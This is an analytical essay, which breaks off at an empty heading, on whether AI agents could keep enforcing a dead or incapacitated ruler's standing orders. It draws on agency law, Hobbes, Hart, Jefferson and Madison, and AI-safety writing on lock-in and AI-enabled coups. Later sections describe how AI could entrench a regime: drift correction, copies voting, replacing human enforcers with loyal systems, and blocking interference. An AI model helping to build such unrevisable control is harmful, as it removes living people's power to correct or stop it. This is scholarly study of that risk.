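# AI systems carrying out the standing orders of a dead or incapacitated ruler

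## The question and the terms it needs

Rulers have always depended on other people to carry out their orders. A general or a censor who learns that the ruler has died can stop work, wait for the next ruler, or start giving orders himself, so a ruler's death has usually changed who governs. That may be less true if the orders are carried out by AI systems that work for long stretches on written instructions. The question is whether such systems could keep enforcing a ruler's will after he has died or can no longer make decisions, so that in effect no living person governs the country.

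Nobody has documented a government of this kind, though parts of it have precedents. Officials hid Stalin's stroke and Kim Jong Il's death from the public for days, and Soviet engineers built a command system, Perimeter, to make a nuclear strike possible after the leadership was dead. Some writers on AI argue that AI could keep a society's institutions in place for a very long time, which they call lock-in.

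### An invented case

Suppose the ruler of a country controls an AI apparatus, meaning a set of AI programs with access to the country's messaging platforms, treasury and police dispatch system. He instructs it to censor a banned movement, pay a monthly bonus to officers in loyal units, and have the police arrest anyone who organises a strike.

One night he has a stroke. He is alive but cannot speak or understand what others say. Four people know: his wife, his doctor, his chief of staff and the head of his guard. The next morning the programs delete several thousand posts, as they did the day before. At the end of the month the officers get their money. In the sixth week some dock workers plan a walkout in a group chat, and the programs identify the organisers and send their names to the police. By evening the police have eleven people in custody. Both the police and the dock workers think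 the police are obeying the ruler.

What kind of government the country now has depends on what the four do next. They may rule in his name. For example, the chief of staff might use the ruler's passwords to raise the officers' pay and release the dockers, and the apparatus would accept the changes as the ruler's own. Somebody would still govern, but the public would be wrong about who. Or the four may announce the stroke, and the vice-president would take over the office and its passwords. He could then scrap the three instructions or keep them as his own orders.

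It is also possible that neither happens. Suppose the apparatus accepts changes only from the ruler in person, after a face and voice check that none of the four can pass, and each of them fears what the other three will do if the news gets out. The deletions, payments and arrests then continue, and nobody revises them.

The country lacks a living principal, meaning a living person on whose behalf and instructions the work is done, only when the apparatus runs on unrevised like this. A docker's family then has nobody to plead with. Secrecy has little to do with it, because even if four people fraudulently rule behind a sick man's name, the family could in principle find them and plead with them, bribe them or overthrow them.

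If the chief of staff does have the passwords but leaves everything as it was, it seems right to count him as ruling, if passively, because he knows he could cancel the arrests tomorrow and has in effect decided to let them go on. The answer is less clear if he has the means without knowing it (the ruler left the passwords in a sealed envelope in his desk), since he could decide whether the arrests continue but isn't doing so.

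Courts enforce statutes passed by legislators who died a century ago, but a living legislature can repeal an old statute, judges can read it narrowly, and prosecutors can decline to enforce it. A constitution that is very hard to amend makes revision slower and harder, but living people can still do it. Private instruments for carrying out a dead person's wishes also depend on the living. Hu and Long (2026), in *Afterlife Delegation Protocol*, point out that a will relies on lawyers and relatives and a trust on mortal trustees, and that Max Brod refused Kafka's request to burn his manuscripts. They present a speculative design for software that would carry out a dead person's will with no custodian who, like Brod, could override it, and they concede that "trust was the safety valve".

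### Principals, agents and the power to revise

The terms "agent" and "principal" come from law. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a widely used summary of American common law, an agent acts "on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control". The model jury instruction in the Ninth Circuit's *Agent and Principal* also depends on control, or the right to it. In both texts the agent is a person, but in this report an agent is a person or an AI system that acts for a principal. AI developers already use these terms in this way. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, sets out how the company Anthropic wants its AI model Claude to behave, and uses "principals" for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act.

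A standing order is an instruction that applies to future events until someone cancels or changes it. "Arrest anyone who organises a strike" is a standing order because it has no last step, whereas the police can finish carrying out "Arrest these eleven people." Human trustees work under a similar arrangement. Bloomberg Government's *OpenClaw Raises Questions on AI Agents Acting as Trustees* describes them as having standing authority, a duty that applies all the time and not only when somebody gives an instruction.

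The power to revise is the practical ability to change or cancel a standing order and have the change obeyed. A bodyguard who knows the password has this power, but a vice-president with a perfect constitutional title lacks it if he cannot make the apparatus accept his commands. Dias Ferreira (2026) makes a similar distinction in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical account of AI agents. He defines a mandate as a record of what an agent may do on a principal's behalf, which the principal created and can revoke. He classes an agent as autonomous if it has no operative mandate, so that no principal retains authority over its behaviour, regardless of who wrote its goals. On this definition, the invented apparatus could become autonomous on the night its ruler died, without any change to its instructions or code.

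Dias Ferreira also separates the principal from the owner, who keeps the system running and can shut it down. The two may be different people. This complicates the invented case, because a technician maintains the servers and could cut the electricity. The apparatus would still be autonomous by Dias Ferreira's definitions, since owning a machine does not give someone authority over its aims. The stricter reading is better for deciding who governs. Switching the apparatus off cancels all three orders, so a technician who could do it, and expect it to stay off, holds a crude form of the power to revise them. He does not hold that power if guards with orders of their own would shoot him before he reached the switch.

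The effective government of a territory is the body whose orders people there in fact obey, whether or not it is lawful. This definition excludes trivial cases, such as a timer that keeps lighting the street lamps after the mayor dies, because the timer governs nobody. It also means that the invented apparatus still needs people to carry out its orders, unless machines make the arrests as well. If one policeman refuses to arrest a docker, the order is unchanged and the programs will send the name to another patrol. But if most of the police refuse, the orders are no longer in force in practice, and the effective government has ended even if the servers are still running.

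### How an AI agent receives lasting instructions

An AI agent in the technical sense is a program built around an AI model that plans and takes steps toward a goal instead of only answering questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that users often state the goal in ordinary language, and developers connect the model to tools such as a memory, a web browser and a computer interface. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent handles tasks that have several steps and uncertain outcomes, with little or no human oversight.

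A language model does not by itself carry an intention over from one session to the next. One common remedy is to write the instruction in a text file, which the surrounding software gives the model every time it starts work, whether or not the person who wrote it is still alive. According to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, the agent program OpenClaw inserts its instruction files into the model's prompt whenever the agent wakes, including at periodic wake-ups about every thirty minutes.

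The manual for the OpenClaw program has a page, *Standing orders*, that describes such orders as giving an agent "permanent operating authority" for a defined programme of work. Each order sets a scope (what the agent may do), triggers (when it should act), approval gates (which actions need a human's consent) and escalation rules (when to stop and ask). In the manual's example, the agent compiles a weekly report every Friday at four, sends it, and flags odd figures for a person to check.

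The ruler's third instruction fits the same form. Its scope is arrests, and its trigger is any message that proposes a strike. Suppose he set no approval gate for arresting ordinary workers but required his personal consent before the police arrest an army officer. After his stroke, the arrests of dockers go ahead as before. When an officer joins the strike, the apparatus sends the ruler a request he cannot read, and that arrest stalls. How much an order depends on a living principal is therefore partly determined by how it is drafted. OpenClaw advises its users to start with narrow authority and to give every programme a clause on when to stop and ask. A ruler who expects enemies to cut him off from his own apparatus has a reason to grant broad authority from the start and leave that clause out.

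In Anthropic's documentation, a "routine" is a saved prompt that runs on the company's servers on a schedule or in response to an event. It runs even when the owner's laptop is closed, without asking for approval. The owner can pause, edit or delete it, and an organisation's administrators can switch routines off for all members, so living people can still change or stop it. Whatever a routine does through the owner's accounts appears under the owner's name. This is convenient in an office, but in the invented country payments and orders would keep going out in the ruler's name, and outsiders would naturally take them as signs that he was still governing.

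Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule* describes the other design. Recurring tasks of this lighter kind expire seven days after the user creates them, which "bounds how long a forgotten loop can run". If the ruler's system had followed that rule, the arrests would have stopped within a week of his last renewal, unless someone else could renew them.

Without such a limit, the system may not detect the ruler's death. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) imagines AI agents that hold their own money on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls, and keep running after their owners die. Their payments still clear and, in the paper's words, "delegation continues without a delegator". But the owner no longer monitors or corrects the agent, so nobody notices if its behaviour starts to shift. The paper is design fiction and proves nothing about states, but the same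 problem would arise without a blockchain, in any agent whose instructions include no check on whether the person who wrote them is still alive and capable.

### Trying to do what an absent man wants

Whether the apparatus serves the ruler's wishes is a separate question from whether anyone can stop it. The usual term for serving those wishes is intent alignment. *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, defines an AI, A, as aligned with an operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." Christiano called this idea "intent alignment" in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP. The definition concerns motive and leaves out knowledge and skill. In Christiano's example, an assistant who believes that H likes apples and buys some is still aligned, even though H prefers oranges. The definition also does not require H's wishes to be decent, so an apparatus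 that jails dockers for a tyrant may be perfectly aligned with him.

Christiano admits that "what H wants" is even less clear than "trying". While H can answer, an aligned assistant can partly resolve this by asking about the fruit, and part of its job is to judge when a question is worth the interruption. After the stroke, the apparatus can only infer what the ruler wants. It may infer well from years of records, but nobody can tell it when it has guessed wrong. Intent alignment also leaves open whether the ruler would have wanted the arrests to continue without him. He may have meant them to protect his own rule and not cared what came after.

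### Three tests

The evidence on this subject is of very different kinds, from court intrigues to laboratory experiments, and most of it resembles the invented case in some respects only. Three questions help to keep the resemblances apart:

1. Is anyone alive able to revise the orders?
2. Does anyone know that the ruler is gone?
3. Do the orders cover events that he did not foresee?

The AI systems have a living principal only if someone alive can revise the orders. In that case, that person governs, however discreetly, and the case belongs with those of regents and successors.

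How long the arrangement is likely to last depends on who knows that the ruler is gone. People who know have a reason to contest his place, or at least to wonder why they still obey, while those who do not know will carry on as usual. A ruler might try to make the apparatus detect his absence with a dead man's switch, a device that acts or stops acting when its operator no longer gives a regular signal. In the invented case, this would help only if the four could not give the signal for him.

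To govern, a system carrying out the ruler's orders must be able to respond to events he did not foresee. His order about strikes covers a strike in an industry that did not exist when he gave it, but none of his three orders applies to a flood, a run on the banks or an ultimatum from a neighbour. If nothing responds to such events, the country has an automatic police force but no government. This is also where AI differs most from older machinery. A bank's standing payment goes out after the customer's death without any software that understands language, but it can only send the same sum to the same account. An agent that takes instructions in ordinary words can apply "protect the state" to a situation nobody described to it, though it may not apply the phrase as the ruler would have.

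### Death and incapacity

The invented ruler is alive, and that changes the answers. Incapacity is a living ruler's inability to form or communicate decisions, and unlike death it may end. He may wake in the spring, take charge of his orders again, and object to what the police did in his name. Any of the four who announces the stroke or alters an instruction may have to explain himself to a recovered ruler, which gives them all another reason to do nothing.

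Designers who think about absent principals try to allow for such a return. In Hu and Long's scheme, a person can revise the will until he dies, when it becomes fixed. Any party may file a claim that he has died, others may challenge it, and any authenticated sign of life from him defeats it. This is a sensible guard against declaring people dead too early, but it offers little for the months after a stroke, when a ruler might be able to give a sign of life but not form a decision. He would defeat the claim that he is dead but be unable to change the will. Hu and Long also let each person specify which kind of death should count, including cardiac, brain, legal and "key" death. The invented ruler could suffer something close to key death while still alive. If the stroke has slurred his speech, the voice check may reject him, and he would be locked out of his own government while awake and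 in his right mind.

People still disagree about what an obedient agent should do when its ruler dies or is incapacitated. Harms (2026), in *Should Corrigibility Edge Cases Provoke Shutdown?*, considers a "corrigible" agent, one built to accept correction from its principal. He used to think that an agent whose principal dies should finish any order in progress and then shut down, or turn to a successor if the principal had named one. He now thinks it more corrigible for the agent to stop acting on the world but keep listening, because this makes it easier to correct if it is wrong about the death. The newer answer is clearly better for a ruler who may recover. The older answer also has a problem with standing orders. An order such as "arrest anyone who organises a strike" is never finished, so the agent would never shut down.

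## Whether an order can outlive the person who gave it

Courts faced a version of Harms's problem long before AI agents existed. In these cases, a person authorised someone to act for him and then died or lost mental capacity, but the agent kept acting on his behalf.

### Agents of the dead and of the incapable

Under the American Law Institute's Restatement, a principal's death ends his agent's actual authority only once the agent has notice of it. Older courts were stricter. In *Weber v. Bridgman* (1889), a New York court held that an act under a power of attorney was void because the principal had already died, even though the other party to the deal did not know. Gross, in *Revocation Of Broker's Authority*, approvingly quotes a judgment that "there can be no agent where there is no principal." According to Mukatis (1983), in *Does the Agency Die When the Principal Becomes Mentally Incapacitated?*,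 the Institute's previous Restatement still ended authority without notice, with a few exceptions. The modern rule partly departs from that reasoning to protect people who act honestly without knowing of the death.

Incapacity used to end an agent's authority, just as death did. According to Meiklejohn's *Incompetent Principals, Competent Third Parties, and the Law of Agency* (1986), the traditional reason is that agency rests on the principal's ability to understand what the agent does and to approve or disapprove of it, which a person in a coma cannot do. But *The Durable Power of Attorney Applications and Limitations* observes that the rule took the agent away just when the principal needed him most. The family then had to ask a court for a guardian, a procedure that many people found humiliating, slow and expensive.

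In 1954 Virginia became the first American state to let a power of attorney survive the principal's incapacity if the document said so, and by 2009 every state had a similar law (Hook and Johnson, *The Virginia Uniform Power of Attorney Act*, 2009). Lawyers call such a power durable. The *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006), a model statute for the states from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, reversed the old presumption by making a power durable unless it expressly says otherwise. The drafters assumed that most people would want this. Under the model statute, a power does not expire merely because time has passed, and it continues if the principal is ill, missing or in prison, but it ends when the principal dies.

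The law has good reason to treat incapacity and death differently. An incapacitated man still owns his house, owes his bills and may recover, so his agent still has someone to serve. After his death the house belongs to his heirs, who can choose their own agents. An agent who carried on would be managing their property on the instructions of someone who no longer has a stake in it.

Under the model statute, a court can also review the conduct of an agent who holds a durable power of attorney, and can limit, suspend or end his authority. The court takes over some of the control that the principal has lost, so a living person can still revise the arrangement.

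One of Meiklejohn's cases shows how far an agent can go on broad instructions. In 1965 Lionel Campbell, aged sixty-two and healthy, gave his son a power of attorney to do "any and every act" that Campbell could do through another person. Eleven years later Campbell had a cerebral haemorrhage. The next day his son used Campbell's money to buy a government bond with a face value of $200,000, apparently for about $155,000. The bond paid little interest, but after Campbell's death his estate could use it at face value to pay federal estate tax. Campbell died twenty-three days after the purchase. The government argued that his incapacity had ended his son's authority, but it lost the case. The estate probably saved about $20,000.

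According to Meiklejohn, courts often upheld what an agent under a traditional power had already done for an incapable principal, but refused to let the agent go on representing the principal. In a 1934 California case, an 87-year-old man had authorized his son to run his business until the final distribution of his estate, and then lost capacity. The court upheld an order that kept the son away from the property.

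None of this law binds a dictator's police, and a country is not its ruler's property. Applied by analogy to the invented ruler, though, the law gives an odd result. If he dies and his apparatus cannot learn of it, its authority never ends under the modern rule, because it never has notice of his death. A rule meant to protect agents who act in honest ignorance would then favour a ruler who builds an agent that nobody can inform.

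The result is even odder if the ruler has a stroke. Under the Restatement, a principal's loss of capacity ends an agent's authority only when the agent has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has declared it. The chief of staff saw the ruler collapse but does not know whether he will recover, so for weeks or months he could truthfully say that his own authority was intact.

### Hobbes and the artificial eternity

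Private law can end an agent's authority when the principal dies because heirs, executors and courts can take over. Thomas Hobbes considered the case in which the dead man was himself the authority over the courts. In *Of the Several Kinds of Commonwealth by Institution*, chapter 19 of *Leviathan* (1651), he argues that an absolute monarch's death leaves the people with no sovereign at all. They cannot even elect a new one, because without a sovereign they cannot act as one body. Each may submit to whoever seems best able to protect him, or rely on his own sword, and the result is a war of everyone against everyone.

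Hobbes's remedy is succession, which he calls an "artificial eternity of life". The reigning monarch names his successor, aloud or in writing. If he names nobody, his subjects should follow custom, since "whatsoever custom a man may by a word control, and does not" is evidence of what he wants. If there is no custom, they should presume that he wanted monarchy to continue and preferred his own children as heirs. So the king's will still has an effect after his death, but mainly to put a living person in his place.

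Hobbes treats incapacity separately from death, as the lawyers do. When the crown passes to an infant, or to someone who cannot tell good from evil, another man or an assembly must govern in his name. If the previous monarch left no instructions and no custom settles the matter, the guardian should be whoever has the most interest in preserving the child's authority and the least to gain from his death. A ruler might like the idea of an AI guardian because a program inherits nothing. But Hobbes's guardian must exercise the sovereign's power, including the power to change the sovereign's orders.

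In *Of Civil Laws*, chapter 26 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes argues that the laws of dead kings remain in force by the authority of the present sovereign. If a conqueror lets a defeated people keep their old laws, those laws become the conqueror's, because the legislator is the one "by whose authority they now continue to be laws", not the person who first made them. Similarly, an old custom binds because the present sovereign has said nothing against it, not because of its long use, and it stops binding as soon as he objects.

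On this view no order outlives its author. A living person adopts it, usually by saying nothing, and from then on it is his.

### Rex and his son

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought this explanation got the law wrong. In *Sovereign and Subject*, the fourth chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he criticizes a theory he associates with the jurist John Austin, that law consists of the general orders, backed by threats, of a sovereign whom most people habitually obey and who habitually obeys nobody.

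Hart imagines a king, Rex, who has reigned so long that his subjects obey him out of habit, which requires no opinion on whether he has a right to command them. Then Rex dies, and his son, Rex II, gives his first order. Nobody has yet obeyed the son, and the habit of obeying his father does not make it even probable that anyone will. If law depends only on habit, the order is not yet law, and there is an interregnum in which nobody can make law until the subjects form a habit of obeying Rex II. In real monarchies, the new king's order is usually law at once, and would be even if he died an hour after giving it.

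If law depends on a habit of obeying the ruler who made it, old statutes are also hard to explain. In 1944 an English court convicted a woman of telling fortunes, contrary to the Witchcraft Act of 1735. George II, who was king when the Act was passed, had died in 1760, so nobody was still in the habit of obeying him.

Hart's solution is to replace the habit with a rule that people accept. If most of a town goes to the cinema on Saturday nights, that is a habit, and nobody reproaches a neighbour who stays at home. Chess players, by contrast, treat the way the queen moves as a standard for everyone, so they criticise a player who moves her wrongly and regard the criticism as justified. Hart calls this critical attitude the internal aspect of a rule. A rule can also cover people nobody has met yet. A habit of obeying Rex is tied to Rex, but a rule that the eldest living descendant of a certain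 ancestor makes the law applies to Rex II before he gives his first order, and to Rex I after his death.

Ordinary citizens of a modern state may know little about such rules. Hart thinks it is enough that they go along with the results, provided that officials, above all the courts, accept the rules. In a later chapter, *The Foundations of a Legal System*, he uses the term "rule of recognition" for a rule that tells people what counts as law.

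Hart considers Hobbes's alternative, which he calls the theory of tacit orders, on which the present sovereign commands the old law by not interfering with it when he could. Hart has two main objections. First, a Victorian statute is already law, in the same way as one passed this year, before any court applies it and before any living legislator has had a chance to interfere with it. Second, courts use a test of what counts as valid law, not the present sovereign's silent wishes, to distinguish a Victorian statute that Parliament has never repealed from one that it repealed under Edward VII.

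### A machine that nobody can stop

In the version of the invented case where the chief of staff has the ruler's passwords and changes nothing, he closely fits Hobbes's description of a legislator, since he could stop the arrests. Hart's objection still has some force, because the police arrest dockers in the belief that the ruler gave the order and that his orders count. They have no idea that the chief of staff's silence matters. Hart therefore explains their obedience better, though Hobbes is the better guide to whom the dockers' families should hold responsible.

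Suppose nobody has the passwords or can reach the switch. Silence is evidence of consent only when speaking would make a difference. A prisoner does not consent to being held by staying in a locked cell. So under the theory of tacit orders, the ruler's orders have no living legislator. If the ruler has died and the vice-president has a right to succeed him, the vice-president still lacks the power to repeal a law that troubles him, which Hobbes takes every sovereign to have.

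Hobbes also distinguishes between verifying a command and authorising it. Seals and public registers are only "the testimony and record" of a law, and its authority comes from the sovereign's command. The apparatus only verifies orders, so one that passed the face and voice check last year still counts as valid this year, whether or not there is still a sovereign behind it.

Under Hart's theory, the answer depends on who carries out the arrests. If policemen and judges do, and they accept a rule that the ruler's recorded orders bind everyone until he changes them, those orders could remain law even though nobody alive can amend them. This is because Hart requires that people accept the rule now, but not that anyone have the power of repeal. The officials' acceptance is still a check, since the orders stop being law if the officials stop accepting the rule, as in a revolution.

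If machines make the arrests, no official has to accept any rule. Only orders, threats and obedience remain, and Hart argues in *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules* that these cannot produce the idea of a rule, even when combined with habits. He would presumably say that coercion had replaced law in such a country, but such a country is still possible. Machine enforcement also weakens his point about George II, at least as a point about obedience. After George II died, his threats lapsed unless living officials chose to carry them out. If a machine carries out a dead ruler's threats, a docker who keeps quiet for fear of arrest is obeying the dead ruler in a fairly plain sense.

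The machine can keep old orders in force, but this doesn't solve the problem of Rex II. No successor can give the machine a new order, so the country remains in Hart's interregnum. The machine can deal with new situations only by interpreting the orders it already has.

Hobbes warned that whoever interprets a law can end up making it. He held that short laws are easy to misread and long ones more obscure, that nobody can understand a law well without knowing its purpose, and that the legislator is the one who knows it. The sovereign must therefore appoint the interpreters, or a crafty one can twist the law against the sovereign's meaning, and "the interpreter becomes the legislator". The ruler did appoint the AI system, and it need not be crafty. But for Hobbes a judge's ruling is the sovereign's own, because the judge gives it by the sovereign's authority, and a living sovereign can correct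 a bad one. Once the ruler is dead or incapacitated, nobody can correct an AI system that interprets "protect the state" as a reason to freeze every bank account. The longer the system runs, the more of the country's policy will consist of decisions that no person made.

### Jefferson, Madison and expiry dates

Hobbes and Hart both ask how old laws can bind the living. Thomas Jefferson denied that they rightfully could. His *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (6 September 1789) starts from the principle that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", and that the dead have no powers or rights over it. Usufruct is the right to use a thing and take its produce without owning it outright. Jefferson imagines that earlier French kings had borrowed so much from Genoa that the interest took the whole rent of France. He thinks the living French would plainly not have to hand over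 their country.

Jefferson then works out how long one generation can bind the public. Using the naturalist Buffon's mortality tables, he calculates that half of the adults alive at any moment will be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounds up to 19 years. After that, most of those who agreed to a debt or a law are gone. He concludes that every constitution and every law naturally expires after 19 years, and that enforcing it for longer is "an act of force and not of right".

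Jefferson's figure of 19 years depends on laws being made by a whole generation. His underlying principle is that laws end with the people whose will created them. An autocrat's decree comes from one person's will, so by the same reasoning it should expire the day he dies.

Jefferson argues that a living generation's power to repeal laws it dislikes is not equivalent to having those laws expire, because the people cannot all assemble, their representation is unequal, factions capture the public councils, and bribery corrupts them. He concludes that a law that lapses by itself is easier to manage than one that must be repealed.

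Madison, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (4 February 1790), replies that Jefferson's idea is a great one but would cause trouble in practice. A constitution that needed regular renewal would lose the respect that comes with age, would breed factions, and might lapse with nothing to replace it. He argues that the living also owe the dead for their improvements to the land, and can meet that obligation only by carrying out the wishes that came with the improvements. Some debts, such as the cost of repelling a conquest, benefit people not yet born. If ordinary laws expired, most property rights would too, and people would fight over whether to restore them.

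Madison's solution is tacit assent, the idea that people may be taken to agree to established laws where "no positive dissent appears". He doubts that any society could do without this idea, because nobody born into one ever voted for the rule that the majority decides.

His practical objections also apply to machines. If all the ruler's standing orders lapsed when he died, the officers' bonuses would stop that same month, and armed men with no pay and no commander are a serious danger. A sensible expiry rule might stop the arrests immediately but let payments continue for a time.

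Tacit assent is a much weaker argument in the invented country, because the apparatus deletes dissent and the police arrest the people who organise it. An absence of dissent there may show only that the apparatus works. Madison concedes that the power to repeal a law protects against oppression less well than the chance to reject it when it comes up for renewal. The case for expiry is therefore stronger in a country where nobody can repeal anything than it was in Jefferson's. AI developers can already make instructions expire, as they do with the recurring tasks that delete themselves after seven days.

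### What a dead man wants

These arguments all concern whether anyone ought to obey a dead ruler, but an engineer building an obedient system has a different problem. Christiano defines an AI as intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its principal currently wants. Similarly, under the Restatement, an agent has actual authority only if he reasonably believes, when he acts, that the principal wishes him to act. Taken literally, Christiano's definition means that no agent, however faithful, can be aligned with a dead ruler, because he no longer wants anything.

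That seems too quick, because people have wishes about what happens after their deaths, and it makes sense to write a will. But someone has to decide which wishes count once the world has changed. Suppose the ruler has been dead for three years, and his order was to delete everything the banned movement posts. The movement has since given up politics, and its members run rescue boats and post flood warnings under the old name. Meanwhile, a new group with a different name has taken up the movement's old plan to overthrow the government.

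If the apparatus follows his last explicit words, it deletes the flood warnings and ignores the conspirators. This is absurd, and he would have been furious. The one real merit of this reading is that the apparatus makes no policy of its own, so anyone who has read the order can predict what the apparatus will do and check that it did.

The apparatus might instead follow his wishes as they stood on the day he died, using a preference model built from his letters and past decisions. The model might infer that he banned the movement because he feared an uprising, and the apparatus would then start deleting the new group's posts. The flood warnings are a harder case, because on the day he died he believed that everything the movement did was a cover for rebellion. If the model preserves his beliefs as well as his aims, the apparatus still deletes the warnings, now because of a mistake he would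 have corrected within a week.

The remaining option, and seemingly the best way to serve him, is to ask what he would want if he knew today's facts. He would know that the boats are only boats, so the warnings would stay up and the conspirators' posts would come down. But the answer depends on which facts he is supposed to know, and the most important is that he is dead. If he censored people to keep himself in power, he might have no further use for censorship. If he did it for his son, the answer depends on what has become of the son. Three more years of life might also have changed what he cared about, and no list of facts settles how. A model can be good at predicting a living person's choices, which researchers can test, and still have no correct answer to find here.

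According to Hobbes, a legislator can undo any knot in the law either by finding out the law's purpose or, as Alexander did with his sword, by "making what ends he will", and no other interpreter can do the second. The apparatus can search the ruler's records for his purposes, but it cannot get a new purpose from him, and a living ruler faced with the flood might well have formed one.

Under the Restatement of Agency, an agent's authority ends when circumstances should lead him to conclude that the principal would no longer assent. The rule does not authorise him to do other things the principal might have wanted. An AI system that followed it would stop deleting flood warnings if the ruler would no longer want them deleted, and would leave alone a new group that he never mentioned. As the country changed, more and more of his orders would lapse and nothing would replace them. A ruler who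 wanted his programme to last would therefore have to let the system act on its own guesses about what he would have wanted.

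## The argument that AI could keep a dead ruler's programme running

Whether a system could act on such guesses for years without breaking down or changing its aims is largely a technical question. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) makes the most detailed argument that it could. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. It argues that people could use AGI to build institutions that pursue a chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. The goal could be almost anything, such as revering a religion, banning a weapon, or always doing what a particular group of people would have wanted. An institution that always did what one dead ruler would have wanted would be an ambitious version of the invented apparatus.

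### How an institution might keep its goal

The argument has three steps: people can store a goal without losing any of it, AI systems can carry it out faithfully, and a powerful enough institution can stop anyone from interfering.

Written orders are a poor way to store a goal. The Bible's writers, for example, did not record enough of their views for anyone now to work out what they would have thought about a dilemma created by a new technology. An AI system could store far more of a ruler's views. While he was alive, it could question him about thousands of hypothetical cases, such as a banned movement taking up sea rescue, and keep his answers with his letters and decrees. After his death, other AI systems could ask it about new cases.

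Hardware errors could corrupt the stored system over time, but an institution could keep several copies and repair any that differ from the majority. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of being corrupted in a given year, and a program compares and repairs the copies annually. The chance that most of them are corrupted in the same year is about 0.03% with three copies and about 0.001% with five. These figures assume that the copies fail independently, so an institution would spread them across the world to keep a single fire from destroying them all. This is the easiest part of the argument in the case of a dead ruler, because his programme has to survive only for years, and ordinary backups can manage that.

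Carrying out the goal is harder because human officials have other desires, such as survival and status. If developers learned to give AI systems goals reliably, those systems could do every job the institution needs without competing ambitions. The institution could also test them in a way it can't test human officials, by running copies through thousands of simulated crises, including some that offer a chance to betray it.

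A system that governs has to keep learning, and what it learns may change its goal. Error correction does not prevent this drift, because the system can process new information correctly and still end up with different aims. Finnveden and colleagues propose several remedies. The institution could frequently reset its working systems to a tested state. Where a job requires long experience, less experienced copies could supervise the experienced ones and block any catastrophic action. For an important decision, the institution could start several fresh copies of the original system, brief each one differently, and take a majority vote.

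Suppose an AI system has monitored the docks for three years and now proposes to arrest strikers' wives for feeding their husbands. The institution gives different accounts of the situation to five copies of the system saved on the day the ruler died. Four reject the plan, so the institution drops it and resets the system that proposed it. The vote catches random drift, but it does not help if the original system misunderstood the ruler, because all five copies will share the misunderstanding. If some argument or piece of news regularly led copies astray, a cautious institution could keep its systems away from it. In the extreme case, it could halt philosophy and technological progress altogether.

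The last step is to prevent interference. Finnveden and colleagues assume an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance, perhaps because most of the world's powers agreed to set it up. It could then produce far more loyal AI systems than there are people, and could assign one to watch each person if it had to. They argue that this would be affordable, since renting roughly as much computing power as a human brain uses, by one estimate, already cost only about $10 an hour in 2022. Natural disasters would be a minor threat to an institution that kept spare copies of everything on several continents and did not depend on sunlight for energy.

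Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storage and interference solid. They are somewhat less certain about faithful execution, because they cannot identify and exclude every possible source of drift. They still think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate drift from within. They are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, since it could stagnate. They put the probability that stability is feasible for a trillion years at 20% or more, and above half if no alien civilisation interferes.

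These are all judgements about what people could build if they wanted to and invested enough. Finnveden and colleagues only briefly discuss whether anyone would, and they acknowledge that perhaps almost nobody would choose an institution whose goal they could not later change.

### Doing without supporters

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill describes how a government could use AGI to keep a constitution in force. The government would first train an AGI to understand the constitution and to pursue the goal of enforcing it. It would then give the AGI the power to do so, either by letting it run the country or by designing all police and military machines to obey the constitution and consult the AGI in disputes. It would store copies of the AGI in several places and, as the systems in service learned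 and changed, reload the original to check that they still kept to their goals. MacAskill compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American Constitution.

MacAskill also imagines that Stalin, in the 1950s, had uploaded his mind to a computer or trained an AI to imitate him closely, and had then filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Without outside interference, he argues, such a regime could last indefinitely. But Finnveden and colleagues point out that human goals are partly selfish, so copies of one person could come into conflict as each pursued its own happiness. If thousands of copies of Stalin each wanted to be in charge, their government would probably be unstable. An AI system that aimed to carry out Stalin's programme, rather than to imitate him, would avoid this problem.

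An uploaded Stalin might also not count as dead. If a perfect copy of a man's mind is still the man, the country has a ruler who can change his orders. But an imitation trained on his speeches and letters is only a preference model, and there is much less reason to think he survives in it.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, focuses on a dictator's dependence on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse an order, leak it or go on strike. The paper argues that AI that surpassed top human experts and could control robots would let a leader replace these people with systems loyal to him alone. He would not have to automate the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces could not intervene. Once in power, he could replace even his closest allies. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence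 Explosion* (2025), similarly argue that a regime could ensure permanent loyalty much more easily from AI supporters than from human ones.

Davidson and colleagues focus mainly on how someone might seize power, and mention only briefly that he might use AI to pursue his goals far into the future. But the people he would replace with AI are also the ones who now decide what happens when a ruler dies. If AI does their work, the ruler's programme could continue without interruption after his death.

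It also matters whether the machines are loyal to a man or to an office. In one of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios, a military trains its robots to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule for conflicts between them. If he dies, the law may tell the robots to obey the vice-president while his standing orders tell them to arrest him. Davidson and colleagues discuss three ways for an AI system to resolve an unclear instruction:

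- It could infer what the author meant. They worry that this gives the author too much power, since he may have had intentions that nobody else can find in the text.
- It could predict how an appointed committee would rule.
- It could make its own judgement of what the text reasonably means.

The committee looks like the best way to keep living people involved, provided the AI system asks it for rulings. If the system only predicts the rulings, it can go on doing so after the committee's members are dead too.

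### Drift, rivals, failed alignment and reluctant rulers

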